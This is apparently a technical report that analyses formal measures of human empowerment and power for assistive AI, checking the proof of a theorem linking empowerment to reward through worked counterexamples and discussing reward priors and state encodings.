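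Heitzig and Potham attribute the decline to bounded rationality, but it also requires a preference for reliability. Without that preference, at ζ = 1, the optimal menu is infinite, and for β = 2 power keeps rising towards 2.9 bits. Goal-averaged reward doesn't decline with menu length either. With independent uniform rewards, a chooser with β = 2 gets 0.5 from one option and approaches 0.66 as the menu grows. There may be a more direct way to model the penalty for long menus. Heitzig and Potham's 2025 model lets the rationality coefficient vary from state to state, which could represent a person who chooses worse when there is more to read.

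For several people, the measure also needs a rule for weighing one person's power against another's. Heitzig and Potham use the aggregate −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI), summed over people, where ξ sets the aversion to inequality. At ξ = 1, reducing one person from 1 bit to 0 outweighs any gain for one other person who also started at 1 bit. They acknowledge that this may look extreme and defend it as a minimal individual right. Neither empowerment nor average optimal value contains such a rule, since both describe a single agent.

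This metric depends on a model of how people behave given their goals. Capacity requires only the transition probabilities, while average optimal value adds a reward distribution and assumes perfect choice. An error in the behaviour model changes the system's estimate of a person's power. Heitzig and Potham warn that a system could end up with convenient but inaccurate models, a kind of wishful thinking, and they call for independent red-teaming of the whole approach. The 2026 paper supports the metric with proofs and stylized cases, and leaves scalable estimation and empirical validation to a companion paper.

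## The theorem that bounds reward by empowerment

Heitzig and Potham's metric needs a model of how people pursue each possible goal. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, a 2024 NeurIPS paper by Myers and colleagues, proposes an assistant meant to work without one. The assistant observes what a human does and the resulting state of the world, and it maximizes the human's effective empowerment. The paper's Theorem 3.1 is the reason to expect this to help. Myers and colleagues believe the theorem is the first formal link between maximizing empowerment and maximizing reward.

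The human and the assistant, which the paper calls a robot, act in the same MDP. The next state depends on both of their actions, and the reward depends on the state. Only the human knows the reward function. Researchers call this an assistance game. In the usual solution, the robot infers the reward function from the human's behaviour and then optimizes it. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers et al., 2025) describes the empowerment approach as a special case of this game, with empowerment as a proxy for the human's reward function.

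The theorem states that for γ close enough to 1 and any β above 0,

√E ≤ (β / e) × J.

Here E is the human's effective empowerment in nats, summed over the run with discounting, and e is about 2.718. J is goal-averaged reward, the value of the human's actual policy alongside this robot, averaged over starting states and reward functions. The distribution of reward functions can represent the robot's uncertainty about one person, the skills that one person might attempt, or a population of people who want different things. The paper does not say how close to 1 the discount factor has to be.

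Rearranging the inequality gives a lower bound on reward, J ≥ (e / β) × √E. If the summed empowerment is 0.01 nats, the bound is 0.27 for a human with β = 1, 0.14 for β = 2 and 0.03 for β = 10. The bound is weaker for more rational people because a very rational person acts decisively even when little is at stake, so informative actions are weaker evidence that the person is getting much reward.

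A higher lower bound on reward doesn't always mean a higher reward. If J is well above the bound, an assistant could raise E while lowering J, and the inequality would still hold.

### The three assumptions

The theorem names two assumptions, skill coverage and ergodicity. The third, Boltzmann rationality, is part of the paper's description of the human.

Skill coverage is the uniform-reward assumption. The paper prints it as

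(R + 1/|S|) × 1/(1 − γ) ~ Uniform(simplex over states),

where |S| is the number of states. Every way of dividing one unit of reward among the states is equally likely. Most of these divisions are blends. In the nine-cell grid, the chance that any single cell gets more than half of the reward is only 3.5%, so the human rarely has a goal as simple as "reach the top right corner".

The printed reward formula doesn't match the paper's other statements about rewards and values. If X is the random division, the formula gives R = (1 − γ)X − 1/|S|, which makes every reward negative in the nine-cell grid with γ = 0.9. The paper describes the rewards as having zero mean, which would require R = (1 − γ)(X − 1/|S|), and it also states that J lies between 0 and 1, which fits R = (1 − γ)X. The three versions differ only by a constant subtracted from every reward, which lowers the value of every action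 equally. A Boltzmann-rational human therefore behaves the same way in all three, and E stays the same while J changes. The proof relies on values between 0 and 1, so the unshifted version, R = (1 − γ)X, is the one to use.

In that version, every state has the same expected reward, so a human who ignores the goal gets J = 1/|S| whatever they do, which is 0.11 in the nine-cell grid. They can only do better by acting on the goal. The most they can get is 0.31, the best cell's expected share of the reward, if they could spend all their time there.

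The ergodicity condition, as printed, is the weak one from earlier. For some pair of human and robot policies, the future state s⁺ must satisfy

P(s⁺ = s | s₀) > 0 for every state s and every γ between 0 and 1.

The paper notes that this holds automatically if the MDP resets to a distribution that covers all states, but the proof uses ergodicity in the usual sense.

The human is Boltzmann-rational, with values Q(s, a) that depend on the reward function and on both policies. The human therefore knows how the robot behaves and adapts when the robot's policy changes. Myers and colleagues compare the robot's task to finding an equilibrium between its own objective and the human's response. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) justifies this model of the human. Suppose we know only that a person's expected reward is within some margin of the best possible. Of all the choice distributions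 that fit, the Boltzmann distribution has the highest entropy, so it adds no further assumptions about the person. A smaller margin corresponds to a larger β.

### Adding up the steps

The proof is a chain of inequalities:

E ≤ I(s⁺; A | h) ≤ I(R; A | h) ≤ ((β / e) × E[Q])² ≤ ((β / e) × J)².

A is a sequence of human actions, h is the history of states and human actions before it, and E[Q] is the expected value of the sequence. The inequalities hold in the limit as γ approaches 1. Taking square roots at both ends then gives the theorem.

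A small example illustrates each step of the argument. A human moves between two rooms by choosing left or right, and the choice determines the next room. Only one room gives reward, and an observer considers each room equally likely to be that one. (Under the uniform-reward assumption the rooms would usually share the reward, but putting it all in one room simplifies the arithmetic.) At each time step, the human picks the rewarding room with probability 0.9.

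The first inequality relies on the chain rule for mutual information, by which the information in a sequence of actions equals the information in the first action, plus what the second adds once the first is known, and so on. Each term in E is one of these additions, because the paper's analysis conditions it on the whole history. Discounting can only make these terms smaller.

| Actions observed | Information about the goal (bits) | Information about the room in the far future (bits) |
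|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.531 | 0.320 |
| 2 | 0.742 | 0.411 |
| 3 | 0.862 | 0.471 |
| all | 1 | 0.531 |

The first action gives the observer 0.531 bits of information about the goal, the second adds 0.211 and the third adds 0.120. The gains shrink because the observer already knows most of what there is to learn, and the total cannot exceed 1 bit.

This explains how a discounted sum could stay below a fixed bound even at a long horizon, but the explanation depends on conditioning on the history. If the observer saw only the current room, every action after the first would carry another 0.211 bits about the goal, however long the run had lasted, and the discounted sum at γ = 0.99 would be 21 bits. The paper's main definition and its analysis differ on whether to condition on the history. Myers and colleagues consider the difference irrelevant in practice if the state records the history, but the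 state in the two-room world does not.

### Lemma B.1 replaces the future state with the goal

For any length of action sequence, Lemma B.1 states that

lim inf I(s⁺; A | h) ≤ I(R; A | h) as γ → 1.

In words, when the horizon is long enough, the human's actions carry no more information about the future state than about the reward function.

The argument has two parts. With γ near 1, the future state s⁺ usually lies very far ahead. In an ergodic MDP, its distribution then approaches the long-run distribution of the two policies, regardless of the current state or the next few actions. The robot's policy is fixed, and the reward function determines the human's policy through the Boltzmann formula. So once the reward function is known, the human's current actions provide no further information about the far future. The paper writes this as

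A → R → s⁺,

and applies the data processing inequality.

The data processing inequality requires only that A and s⁺ be independent given R. This condition is the same whichever way the first arrow points, so the inequality applies even though the reward function produces the actions, not the reverse. In the table, the numbers on the right are smaller than those on the left because the human is in the rewarding room only 90% of the time, which makes the far-future room a noisy indicator of the goal.

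Without ergodicity the lemma can fail. Suppose the human starts in a hallway between two rooms that each lock permanently behind anyone who enters, and β is close to 0, so the human chooses almost at random. The first action then carries 1 bit of information about the far future but almost none about the goal, while the inequality requires the first amount to be at most the second. This world is not ergodic, but it satisfies the paper's stated condition for ergodicity because the human can get from the hallway to either room.

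### What empowerment measures at a long horizon

In the limit that Lemma B.1 describes, a single action no longer influences the future state s⁺. In the two-room world, the first action gives an observer who already knows the goal 0.469 bits of information about the next room and none about any later room, because the human chooses again at every step. As γ approaches 1, s⁺ is almost never the next room, so the measured empowerment approaches zero.

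An observer who doesn't know the goal still gets 0.320 bits from the same action. When the human goes left, the observer infers that the human probably wants to be in the left room and so will probably be there much later. If someone had pushed the human into the wrong room at the first step, the far future would have been the same.

So the quantity in the theorem depends both on how much the actions reveal about the goal and on how much the goal affects the long-run outcome. The data processing inequality applies to the second link too, so the actions cannot contain more information about s⁺ than the goal does. In the two-room world, the goal contains 0.531 bits of information about the far-future room. If a robot always carried the human back to the left room, the human's actions might still reveal the goal, but they would contain no information about the far future. The limit therefore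 still measures empowerment in a reasonable sense, because it is high only if what the human wants affects the long-run outcome.

For an assistant, the limit means that empowerment is highest in a world where people with different goals act differently and end up in different places. At a long horizon, the goal is the only connection between the human's current action and the far future, so a model that predicts one from the other has to capture the information about goals contained in actions, even if nothing in it is labeled as a goal. This is still consistent with the paper's title, which describes assistance without inferring rewards, because the robot never calculates a probability for any reward function.

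The two-room example raises β as γ approaches 1, whereas the theorem keeps β fixed. Because rewards are multiplied by 1 − γ, a single step matters less as the horizon grows. To keep choosing the right room nine times out of ten, the human needs β ≈ 24 at γ = 0.9 and β ≈ 222 at γ = 0.99. With a fixed β, the human's choices would become closer to random, and the actions would stop revealing the goal.

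### Lemmas B.2 and B.3 turn information into value

The rest of the proof must show that a human whose actions reveal a lot about the goal also gets a lot of reward. It starts from the entropy of the human's choices.

Lemma B.2 concerns a single Boltzmann choice among k options whose values lie between 0 and 1. The entropy of such a choice, in nats, is at least

ln k − (β / e)².

Since ln k is the entropy of a uniform choice among k options, the lemma limits how far the entropy of a Boltzmann choice can fall below that maximum. The paper derives the bound from what it treats as the worst case, in which one option has value 1 and the others have value 0.

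A short derivation also covers every case. At β = 0 the entropy is ln k. As β increases, the entropy falls at a rate equal to β times the variance of the options' values under the current choice probabilities. Values between 0 and 1 have a variance of at most 1/4, so the total fall is at most β²/8, slightly less than the β²/e² ≈ 0.135β² in the lemma. The square root in the theorem arises because a weak preference shifts the choice probabilities in proportion to β but lowers the entropy only in proportion to β².

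The lemma depends on the scale of the rewards. Suppose again that the agent is in the centre of the nine-cell grid and wants to reach a corner, with γ = 0.9 and β = 1. With rewards multiplied by 1 − γ, its choice falls short of maximum entropy by about 0.002 nats, well within the lemma's limit of 0.135. Without the scaling, the shortfall is 0.199 nats, and the lemma fails. The proof needs the uniform-reward assumption here to set the scale, because it makes the rewards add up to a fixed total, which keeps values below 1.

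The proof never directly uses the assumption that the reward distribution is uniform. Myers and colleagues say the argument also works for some other reward distributions, but that in general the objective would need a correction term favouring states that are more likely to be rewarded.

Lemma B.3 begins with the definition of mutual information:

I(R; A | h) = H(A | h) − H(A | R, h).

The first term is an observer's uncertainty about the human's actions without knowing the goal, and it is at most the entropy of a uniform choice among all action sequences. The second term is the uncertainty that remains once the goal is known. The information about the goal is therefore at most the amount by which the second term falls short of that maximum entropy. Lemma B.2 limits this shortfall, so the information is at most (β / e)².

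This ceiling doesn't mention value, so the proof needs another idea. If the options differ in value by at most w, where w is less than 1, Lemma B.2 applies with βw in place of β, and the ceiling drops to (βw / e)². Informative choices therefore require that something be at stake. The paper's inequality has the same form, but where w would be it has the expected value of the human's actions minus that of random actions. This difference is never larger than w, so the substitution lowers the ceiling further, and Lemma B.2 alone does not justify it. The paper then drops the value of the random actions, which is at least 0, and arrives at

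I(R; A | h) ≤ ((β / e) × E[Q])² as γ → 1.

The last inequality in the chain replaces the value of the human's actions from the current state with J, which is an average over starting states. The paper gives no separate argument for this step. In an ergodic MDP, scaled values depend less on the starting state as γ approaches 1, so this step also requires ergodicity.

Boltzmann rationality ensures that the human's actions are informative about their goal because the human pursues reward rather than avoiding it. A contrary person in the two-room world might pick the unrewarding room nine times out of ten. An observer who knows about this habit learns as much from each action as before. Mutual information measures only how closely actions and goals are related, so every number in the table stays the same, but the share of time in the rewarding room falls from 90% to 10%. Lemma B.3 excludes contrary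 people by assuming that better actions are always more likely.

Heitzig and Potham note that, when ζ = 1, the proof of their inequality between empowerment and power resembles a derivation by Myers and colleagues. Their inequality stops holding as β falls because it uses channel capacity, which stays the same however badly the person chooses. The theorem instead uses effective empowerment, which in the long-horizon limit also falls when a person's choices become more random, so a bound for every β is at least conceivable.

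### The version for a single agent

Song and colleagues adapt the theorem to a single agent built on a language model, in an appendix titled "Empowerment as Proxy for Power". There is no separate human, so the agent has the reward function and empowerment is computed from its own actions. The assumption about rewards is the same, but the ergodicity condition now concerns the agent's policy. The accompanying text still refers to a human and a robot. The appendix refers readers to the 2024 paper for the full proofs, so an error in those proofs would affect both versions wherever they overlap.

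Song and colleagues list Boltzmann rationality as a third assumption and state it for whole sequences of actions, so the agent chooses a sequence with probability proportional to exp(β × expected discounted reward of the sequence). In the original, the human makes a Boltzmann choice at each step. The sequence version is closer to what Lemma B.3 needs, because the lemma treats the sequence as one choice among many. But it is a less natural model of behaviour, since an agent that picks a whole sequence in advance cannot react when something unexpected happens.

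Another change is that Song and colleagues describe the history term as the state at time t, whereas the 2024 analysis conditions on all past states and actions. An observer who remembers only the current state keeps relearning the goal, as in the two-room world, so the discounted sum can grow with the horizon.

The largest change is in the reward objective, which now includes an entropy term:

J = E[Σ γᵗ (R(sₜ, aₜ) − (1/β) log π(aₜ | sₜ))].

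The second part rewards the agent for being unpredictable. Reinforcement learning often uses terms like this to keep an agent exploring, and an objective that includes one is called soft. Myers and colleagues also call the human's objective a soft value, but their formula for it contains only rewards.

The entropy term can dominate J. An agent that chooses at random among five actions gains ln 5 = 1.61 nats of entropy at each step. With γ = 0.9 and β = 1, this adds 16.1 to J, while the rewards add at most 1. At γ = 0.99, the entropy adds 161. A lower bound on this version of J therefore guarantees very little about task performance, because an agent can meet the bound by acting at random. Song and colleagues cite the result in their main text as a lower bound on mean discounted reward without the entropy term, and they compare their measurements with plain task reward. The original form of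 the theorem supports that use better than the form in their appendix.

The word "power" in the appendix's title also needs interpretation, because the theorem bounds goal-averaged reward under the agent's actual policy, not Turner and colleagues' average optimal value. A capable agent in a world with few options and a less capable agent in a world with many could have the same goal-averaged reward, but the second would have more power in Turner and colleagues' sense.

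For every reward function, the optimal policy earns at least as much as the agent's actual policy, so a lower bound on goal-averaged reward without the entropy term is also a lower bound on average optimal value when γ is near 1. If the theorem holds, high effective empowerment is therefore evidence of power in both senses. However, an agent that could reach any goal but acts at random has little effective empowerment at a long horizon, so low effective empowerment does not show that an agent lacks power.

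## Checking the proof and the strength of the bound

The theorem as printed in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* is false, and its proof has gaps. The paper's public record shows three versions, the last from 16 January 2025, and no erratum as of February 2026. All calculations in this section were done for this report.

### What the printed reward formula implies

The printed formula R = (1 − γ)X − 1/|S|, where X is again the random division of reward among the states, gives a mean reward of −γ/|S|, but the paper's text gives zero. The human loses 1/|S| at every step, for a discounted total of 1/(|S|(1 − γ)). With three states and γ = 0.99, this total is about 33, while the rest of J lies between 0 and 1, so J is negative. A square root cannot be smaller than a negative number, so the theorem as printed fails in every world once γ is near 1.

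We can avoid this by reading the rewards as either nonnegative, R = (1 − γ)X, or zero-mean, R = (1 − γ)(X − 1/|S|). E is the same under both readings, but J is 1/|S| higher with nonnegative rewards. The choice matters, so the tests below use both.

### A choice between two locked rooms

The counterexample to Lemma B.1, a hallway with two rooms that lock behind anyone who enters, is also a counterexample to the theorem when β = 1 and γ is close to 1.

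An observer who doesn't know the goal considers left and right equally likely. The action determines which room the human stays in, so it provides ln 2 = 0.693 nats of information about the future state. Later actions have no effect, so the later terms of the sum are zero. The left side of the inequality is therefore √0.693 = 0.83.

To compute the right side of the bound, let D be the left room's share of the reward minus the right room's share. With γ near 1, the two actions differ in value by D, and the human goes left with probability 1/(1 + e^(−D)), which is roughly 1/2 + D/4. The human therefore gains about D/4 × D = D²/4 over tossing a coin. In a world of three states, D² averages 1/6, so the average gain is about 1/24, or 0.040 without the approximation. With zero-mean rewards, J is 0.040 and the right side is 0.040/2.718 = 0.015. With nonnegative rewards, J is 1/3 + 0.040 = 0.374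 and the right side is 0.14.

The inequality fails by a wide margin either way. At β = 1, no other reward distribution could make it hold, because J is at most 1 and the right side is therefore at most 1/e ≈ 0.37.

The reachability condition as stated allows this world, because the hallway counts as reached after a delay of zero steps. If the delay must be at least one step, a tiny chance of staying in the hallway is enough to satisfy the condition. But the proof works only if the distant future doesn't depend on what the human does now, and in this world it depends entirely on that.

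### Two rooms with free movement

Requiring ergodicity in the usual sense rules out locked rooms, so I consider a human who chooses at every step which of two rooms to be in next, with β = 1 and γ = 0.99.

The future state s⁺ is the very next room with probability 0.01. Otherwise it is a later room, which the current action barely affects. Seeing the human choose left therefore raises the probability that s⁺ is the left room from 0.5 to 0.505. The information in one action is ln 2 − H(0.505), which is about 2 × 0.005² = 0.00005 nats. Summing over time with a discount factor of 0.99 multiplies this by 100, so E = 0.005 and its square root is 0.07.

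A single step in the better room is now worth very little, as the two actions differ in value by only γ(1 − γ)D = 0.0099D. The human therefore goes left with probability about 0.5 + 0.0025D. With two states, D² averages 1/3, so the average gain over random choice is 0.0025/3 = 0.0008. With zero-mean rewards, the right side of the bound is 0.0008/2.718 = 0.0003, and the left side is more than 200 times as large.

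With nonnegative rewards, J is 0.5008 and the right side is 0.18, so the inequality holds. But a human who chooses by coin toss at every step already gets 0.5. This reward from random choice shrinks as the world grows, and with four rooms instead of two the inequality fails even for nonnegative rewards.

| World, β = 1 | √E | Right side, nonnegative rewards | Right side, zero-mean rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
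| Two locked rooms, γ near 1 | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.015 |
| Two rooms, free movement, γ = 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.0003 |
| Four rooms, free movement, γ = 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.0001 |

The theorem applies only for γ close enough to 1, so the last row doesn't refute it for nonnegative rewards. With β fixed, E tends to zero as γ approaches 1 in any finite world that stays ergodic when the human acts at random. J tends to 1/|S|, and the right side tends to β/(e|S|), which is positive. So the theorem is true for these worlds with nonnegative rewards, but only trivially, because empowerment vanishes while a human who does nothing in particular still gets some reward.

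How close γ must be to 1 depends on the number of states. With β = 1 and free movement, γ must exceed roughly 0.93 for two rooms and roughly 0.9996 for nine. Myers and colleagues used a lower discount factor, 0.9, to train the assistant in their gridworld comparison.

For zero-mean rewards, the error is in the last line of the proof. The proof compares the limits of the two sides as γ approaches 1 and concludes that the same inequality holds for every γ near 1. This works if one limit is strictly larger, but both limits are zero in the two-room world, where E is about (1 − γ)/2 and the square of the right side is about ((1 − γ)/(12e))². The second goes to zero much faster, so the violation gets worse as the horizon grows. At γ = 0.999, the left side of the theorem is about 730 times the right side.

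The proof also uses a lower limit (lim inf) of E. Even a strict inequality for that limit would only show that the result holds for some values of γ arbitrarily close to 1, while the theorem claims it for all γ near 1.

### Control that the human doesn't use

Both failures occur because empowerment counts all of the human's influence over which room comes next, even when the human chooses almost at random, while reward depends on whether the choice is related to the goal. In the locked rooms, the action carries 0.693 nats of information about the future room but only 0.020 nats about the goal. With free movement, the discounted sums are 0.005 and 0.0004 nats.

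The locked rooms example shows that effective empowerment avoids this problem only if the process is ergodic. In that case, it falls in the long-horizon limit as a person's choices become more random. But when a choice has permanent effects, a person who tosses a coin has at least as much effective empowerment as one who decides carefully, because the coin toss attains the channel capacity.

Heitzig and Potham's metric does reflect the difference. Suppose the room the person wants to be in has value 1 and the other room has value 0. At β = 1, the person gets into the desired room with probability e/(e + 1) = 0.73, whichever room it is. With ζ = 1, their power is log₂(0.73 + 0.73) = 0.55 bits at β = 1 and 0 bits at β = 0. Empowerment is 1 bit in both cases.

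The inequality does hold in the locked rooms if the human is rational enough. Raising β leaves E at 0.693 nats, because an observer still expects left and right equally often, but it raises J, and β is also a factor on the right-hand side. With zero-mean rewards, the inequality holds from β ≈ 14, where the human picks the better room 91% of the time. With nonnegative rewards, it holds from β ≈ 5.

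With free movement and zero-mean rewards, the inequality at γ = 0.99 holds once β reaches about 17. At that β the human picks the better room only 52% of the time, so competence has little to do with why the inequality holds. At γ = 0.999, β must reach about 28, and the required value keeps rising as γ approaches 1. For any fixed β, the inequality therefore fails for all γ close enough to 1. This contradicts the theorem, which states that the inequality holds for every β above 0 once γ is large enough.

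Another possible fix is to count unpredictability as reward, as Song and colleagues do in their version. A remark after the theorem in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* suggests the same reading by calling the human's objective "MaxEnt" (maximum entropy). In the freely connected rooms, a nearly random human then earns ln 2 = 0.693 per step, or 69.3 in total at γ = 0.99 and β = 1. The right side becomes 69.3/2.718 = 25.5, while the left side is 0.07.

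This would be equally true of a human with no goals. An action cannot carry more information about the future than its own entropy, so an objective that rewards entropy directly rewards something empowerment requires. In the locked-rooms example, there is a single decision, so the entropy bonus of 0.693 is added only once. With nonnegative rewards, the right side is (0.374 + 0.693)/2.718 = 0.39, and the theorem still fails. If each room also had two useless buttons for the human to press at random, the bonus would accumulate at every step until the inequality held, even though the human would reach no goal more often than before.

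### Where the proof loses the link to value

Lemma B.2, the lower bound on the entropy of a Boltzmann choice, is correct. The variance argument that gave the slightly better constant β²/8 is the one used to prove Hoeffding's lemma. The paper's derivation is incomplete because the case it treats as the worst, with one option worth 1 and the rest worth 0, isn't always the worst. With ten options and β = 1, the entropy is 0.073 nats below its maximum in that case, but 0.111 nats below when five options are worth 1 and five are worth 0. Both gaps are smaller than β²/8 = 0.125 and the paper's 0.135, so neither contradicts the lemma.

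Lemma B.3 incorrectly bounds the entropy of a sequence of K actions by ln(K|A|), where |A| is the number of actions. There are |A|^K such sequences, so the bound should be K ln|A|. For example, a sequence of three moves in the nine-cell grid can have an entropy of ln 125 = 4.83 nats, well above the printed bound of ln 15 = 2.71. The error is harmless because Lemma B.2 holds for any number of options.

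The serious error in the proof is the unjustified step from the range of action values to the human's expected gain over random actions, since the two can differ enormously. When β is small, the information that an action carries about the goal grows like β². The gain over random choice grows like β, so the paper's upper bound, (β/e × gain)², grows like β⁴. For small enough β, the bound is therefore smaller than the information it is supposed to bound.

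In the locked rooms, the bound already fails at β = 1. The action carries 0.0199 nats about the goal, but the ceiling is (0.0403/2.718)² = 0.00022 nats, about ninety times too low. The paper then raises the ceiling by no longer subtracting the value of random actions. With nonnegative rewards, this gives (0.374/2.718)² = 0.0189 nats, which is still slightly too low.

A correct version is not hard to find. The shortfall from maximum entropy is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the Boltzmann choice from a uniform choice, and this equals

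β × (expected value of the choice) − ln(average of e^(β × value) over all options).

By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm is at least β times the average value of the options. The information about the goal is therefore at most β times the gain over random choice:

I(R; A | h) ≤ β × (E[Q] − E[Q of random actions]).

The locked rooms satisfy this inequality, at 0.0199 against 0.0403. The inequality covers a single Boltzmann choice, and also a whole sequence of actions if the agent chooses the sequence all at once, as Song and colleagues assume. It does not directly cover the human in the original theorem, who makes a new Boltzmann choice at each step.

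The first step of the proof, from the discounted sum E to the information in a whole sequence of actions, also needs work. The chain rule adds up information about the same future state, but in the paper's main definition of empowerment the future state lies K steps after the current action, so the target moves forward with every term. In the freely connected rooms, each action carries 0.693 nats about the next room, and ten actions carry 6.93 nats about ten successive rooms, but they can't carry more than 0.693 nats about any single room. When γ is near 1, the targets all lie in the far future and have nearly the same distribution, so a careful argument, which the paper doesn't give, could probably close this gap for ergodic worlds.

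### What a repaired bound would guarantee

If someone repaired the proof and the printed inequality held for a suitable range of β, the lower bound on reward would be (e/β) × √E. With 1 nat of empowerment, this would be 0.27 at β = 10 and 0.027 at β = 100.

In the nine-cell grid with nonnegative rewards, random behaviour earns 0.11 and the best possible behaviour earns 0.31. With 1 nat of empowerment, the lower bound exceeds the best possible reward when β is below about 8.6, so the inequality cannot be true there. When β is above about 24, the bound is lower than what random behaviour earns. The bound could therefore be useful only between these two values.

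The corrected inequality for a single choice avoids these contradictions but weakens in the same way. It guarantees a gain over random choice of at least the actions' information about the goal divided by β, so 1 nat guarantees a gain of at least 0.1 at β = 10 and 0.01 at β = 100. This information cannot exceed the entropy of the actions, so it levels off as β grows, and the guarantee is weakest for the most competent agents.

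A longer horizon loosens the bound further. In the earlier two-room world, one room holds all the reward and the human picks it nine times out of ten. The summed empowerment, conditioned on the history, is about 0.37 nats. At γ = 0.99, the human needs β ≈ 222 to behave this well, so the printed floor is (2.718/222) × √0.37 = 0.007, while the human's actual reward is about 0.9. At γ = 0.999, the required β rises to about 2,200 and the floor drops to 0.0007, although the human is just as successful.

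If β stays fixed instead, the empowerment goes to zero as the horizon grows, so in this world the guarantee disappears in both cases. An observer would also need to know β to compute the lower bound, and measuring empowerment doesn't reveal it.

Even a tight lower bound on reward does not bound it from above, and the noisy menus from the comparison with average optimal value show how an assistant could raise empowerment at the expense of reward. Suppose the assistant can offer a human either two reliable options or eight unreliable ones that each hit their target 60% of the time, and every outcome is permanent. The world has ten states, consisting of the two menus and the eight outcomes. At β = 100 the human nearly always picks the best option, and by symmetry an observer expects each option equally often. Effective empowerment is then 0.69 nats for the two reliable options and 0.63 nats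 for the eight unreliable ones.

An assistant that maximizes empowerment offers the reliable pair. With nonnegative rewards and γ near 1, the human gets about 0.15 from that pair, but would get about 0.19 from the longer menu. The paper's lower bound is about 0.02 for both menus, so the inequality holds whichever menu the assistant picks.

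## When goals are not uniformly distributed

Even a sound version of the bound would apply to reward averaged over goals, so its practical meaning depends on which goals are included. The uniform-reward assumption gives every state the same expected reward. In a kitchen, for example, the cook would be as likely to want dinner burned as to want it ready.

Under this assumption, the similarity between two states also has no effect on how their rewards are related. In the nine-cell grid, the rewards of any two cells have a correlation of −1/8, whether the cells are neighbours or opposite corners. The correlation is negative only because the rewards must add up to 1. Real preferences are usually smoother. For example, someone who wants a room at 20 °C will be almost as happy at 21 °C.

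A large set of similar outcomes is worth less than its size suggests if their rewards are also similar. Suppose each of eight options has a reward equal to the average of two random numbers between 0 and 1, one shared by all eight options and one of its own. The rewards then have a correlation of 0.5, and the best of the eight is worth 0.694 on average. If four options have independent rewards with the same individual distribution, the best of the four is worth 0.712 on average. Empowerment is 3 bits for the eight similar options and 2 bits for the four independent ones, so it ranks the less valuable set higher even though every action works reliably.

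### Dividing the world into states

A uniform prior over states also depends on what the researcher counts as a state. Suppose an agent can enter a left or a right room, where it then stays, and the right room contains a dial with ten positions that the agent can set as it enters. If the researcher counts only the rooms as states, there are two outcomes and the agent's empowerment is 1 bit. If each dial position counts as a separate state, there are eleven outcomes and its empowerment is log₂ 11 ≈ 3.46 bits. An agent with a choice of four rooms, which has 2 bits, therefore ranks above this one when only rooms count and below it when dial positions count too, although the building and the agent's abilities are the same in both cases.

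The split also changes the reward prior. With two states, the right room has half of the expected reward. With eleven, its ten variants together have 10/11, or 91%. A prior intended to express ignorance now strongly favours the right room, only because someone described that room in more detail. Philosophers know this as a problem for the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities should get equal probabilities when we have no reason to prefer one.

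Here the agent picks the variant, and both empowerment and average optimal value rise. With independent uniform rewards, average optimal value rises from 0.667 to 0.917. In the earlier weather example, chance picked the variant, so empowerment stayed the same and average optimal value fell.

Effective empowerment helps only if people ignore the dial. A person who picks each room half of the time and never touches the dial still has 1 bit of effective empowerment. If they absent-mindedly turn the dial to a random position, they have 2.66 bits. Agents on the web have many similar opportunities to change a page in ways unrelated to their task.

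### The dispute over state encodings

Critics have raised the same problem against the power theorems. One online exchange used the example of Pac-Man, where the theorems imply that most reward functions favour staying alive. But if the "game over" state had five googolplex variants, dying would lead to far more possible outcomes than surviving. Alexander Turner accepted that optimal policies would then tend to die immediately, but replied that the state does not have these variants for any agent in question. Once we know how an agent encodes its observations and actions, the environment's dynamics determine the MDP, so the researcher cannot choose it.

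One critic replied that this only moves the choice to the agent's design, since a designer could also give Pac-Man a model with a single "live happily ever after" state. Turner agreed that no encoding is uniquely right. He thought a forecast should combine the real dynamics with beliefs about which architectures people will build and which rewards they will give them. He also thought the choice of encoding plausibly makes little difference in practice, but he did not claim to have shown this.

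Another objection concerned a chatbot whose state records everything written so far. Every sequence of messages leads to its own state, so the possible futures form a regular tree. If rewards are independent, every state has the same average optimal value. Turner agreed and concluded that most goals in such a model favour no particular message.

Empowerment becomes equally uninformative in such a model. If the state in the nine-cell grid recorded every past action, two steps would give 25 outcomes and 4.64 bits from every cell. Without that record, empowerment is 3.17 bits in the centre and 2.58 in a corner. This is a problem for *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, which suggests keeping the history in the state to reconcile its two definitions of empowerment. A state that contains the whole history can never recur, so the MDP is no longer ergodic. Over an endless run,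 the MDP also has infinitely many states, and a uniform prior over the simplex does not exist.

Turner's reply is convincing for an artificial agent, because engineers can look up how its states are encoded. It is less helpful for measuring a person's empowerment, because there is no predefined list of a person's states. The 2005 definition partly addresses this by counting only differences that the agent's sensors can detect. But a person can see all ten positions of the dial and still not care about any of them.

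### Ignorance and the missing correction term

An observer who knows nothing about the goal has no reason to expect more reward in one state than in another. This is the best defence of the uniform prior, but it only supports using a symmetric prior, one that stays the same when we swap the states' labels. The uniform distribution over the simplex is symmetric, but so are independent uniform rewards and a single goal in a random cell. In the comparison of n absorbing states, value grows with empowerment at very different rates under different symmetric priors.

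Observers also usually know something about which goals are likely. A household robot, for example, can safely assume that people prefer cooked food to burned food. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, such knowledge would enter through the correction term for non-uniform priors. The paper does not derive this term, but we can work out what it would have to do.

Let ρ_R(s) be the discounted share of time that the human spends in state s when the reward function is R, and let bars denote averages over reward functions. With rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, goal-averaged reward splits into two parts:

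J = Σ ρ̄(s) R̄(s) + Σ Cov(ρ_R(s), R(s)).

The sum of ρ̄(s) R̄(s) is the reward the human would get by spending the same average time in each state regardless of the goal. The covariance sum is the extra reward from adapting to the goal. Under the uniform-reward assumption, R̄(s) is 1/|S| everywhere, so the first sum is the same in every world with the same states, and an assistant can ignore it. Under any prior that favours some states, the assistant has to include it.

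For example, an assistant might offer a person a choice of either two meals or eight wallpaper patterns. The person wants exactly one of these ten things, picks it if it is on offer, and otherwise chooses at random.

| | Two meals | Eight wallpapers |
|---|---|---|
| Effective empowerment | 1 bit | 3 bits |
| J if all ten goals are equally likely | 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 | 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.8 |
| J if each meal has probability 0.4 and each wallpaper 0.025 | 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 | 0.025 + 0.175 = 0.2 |

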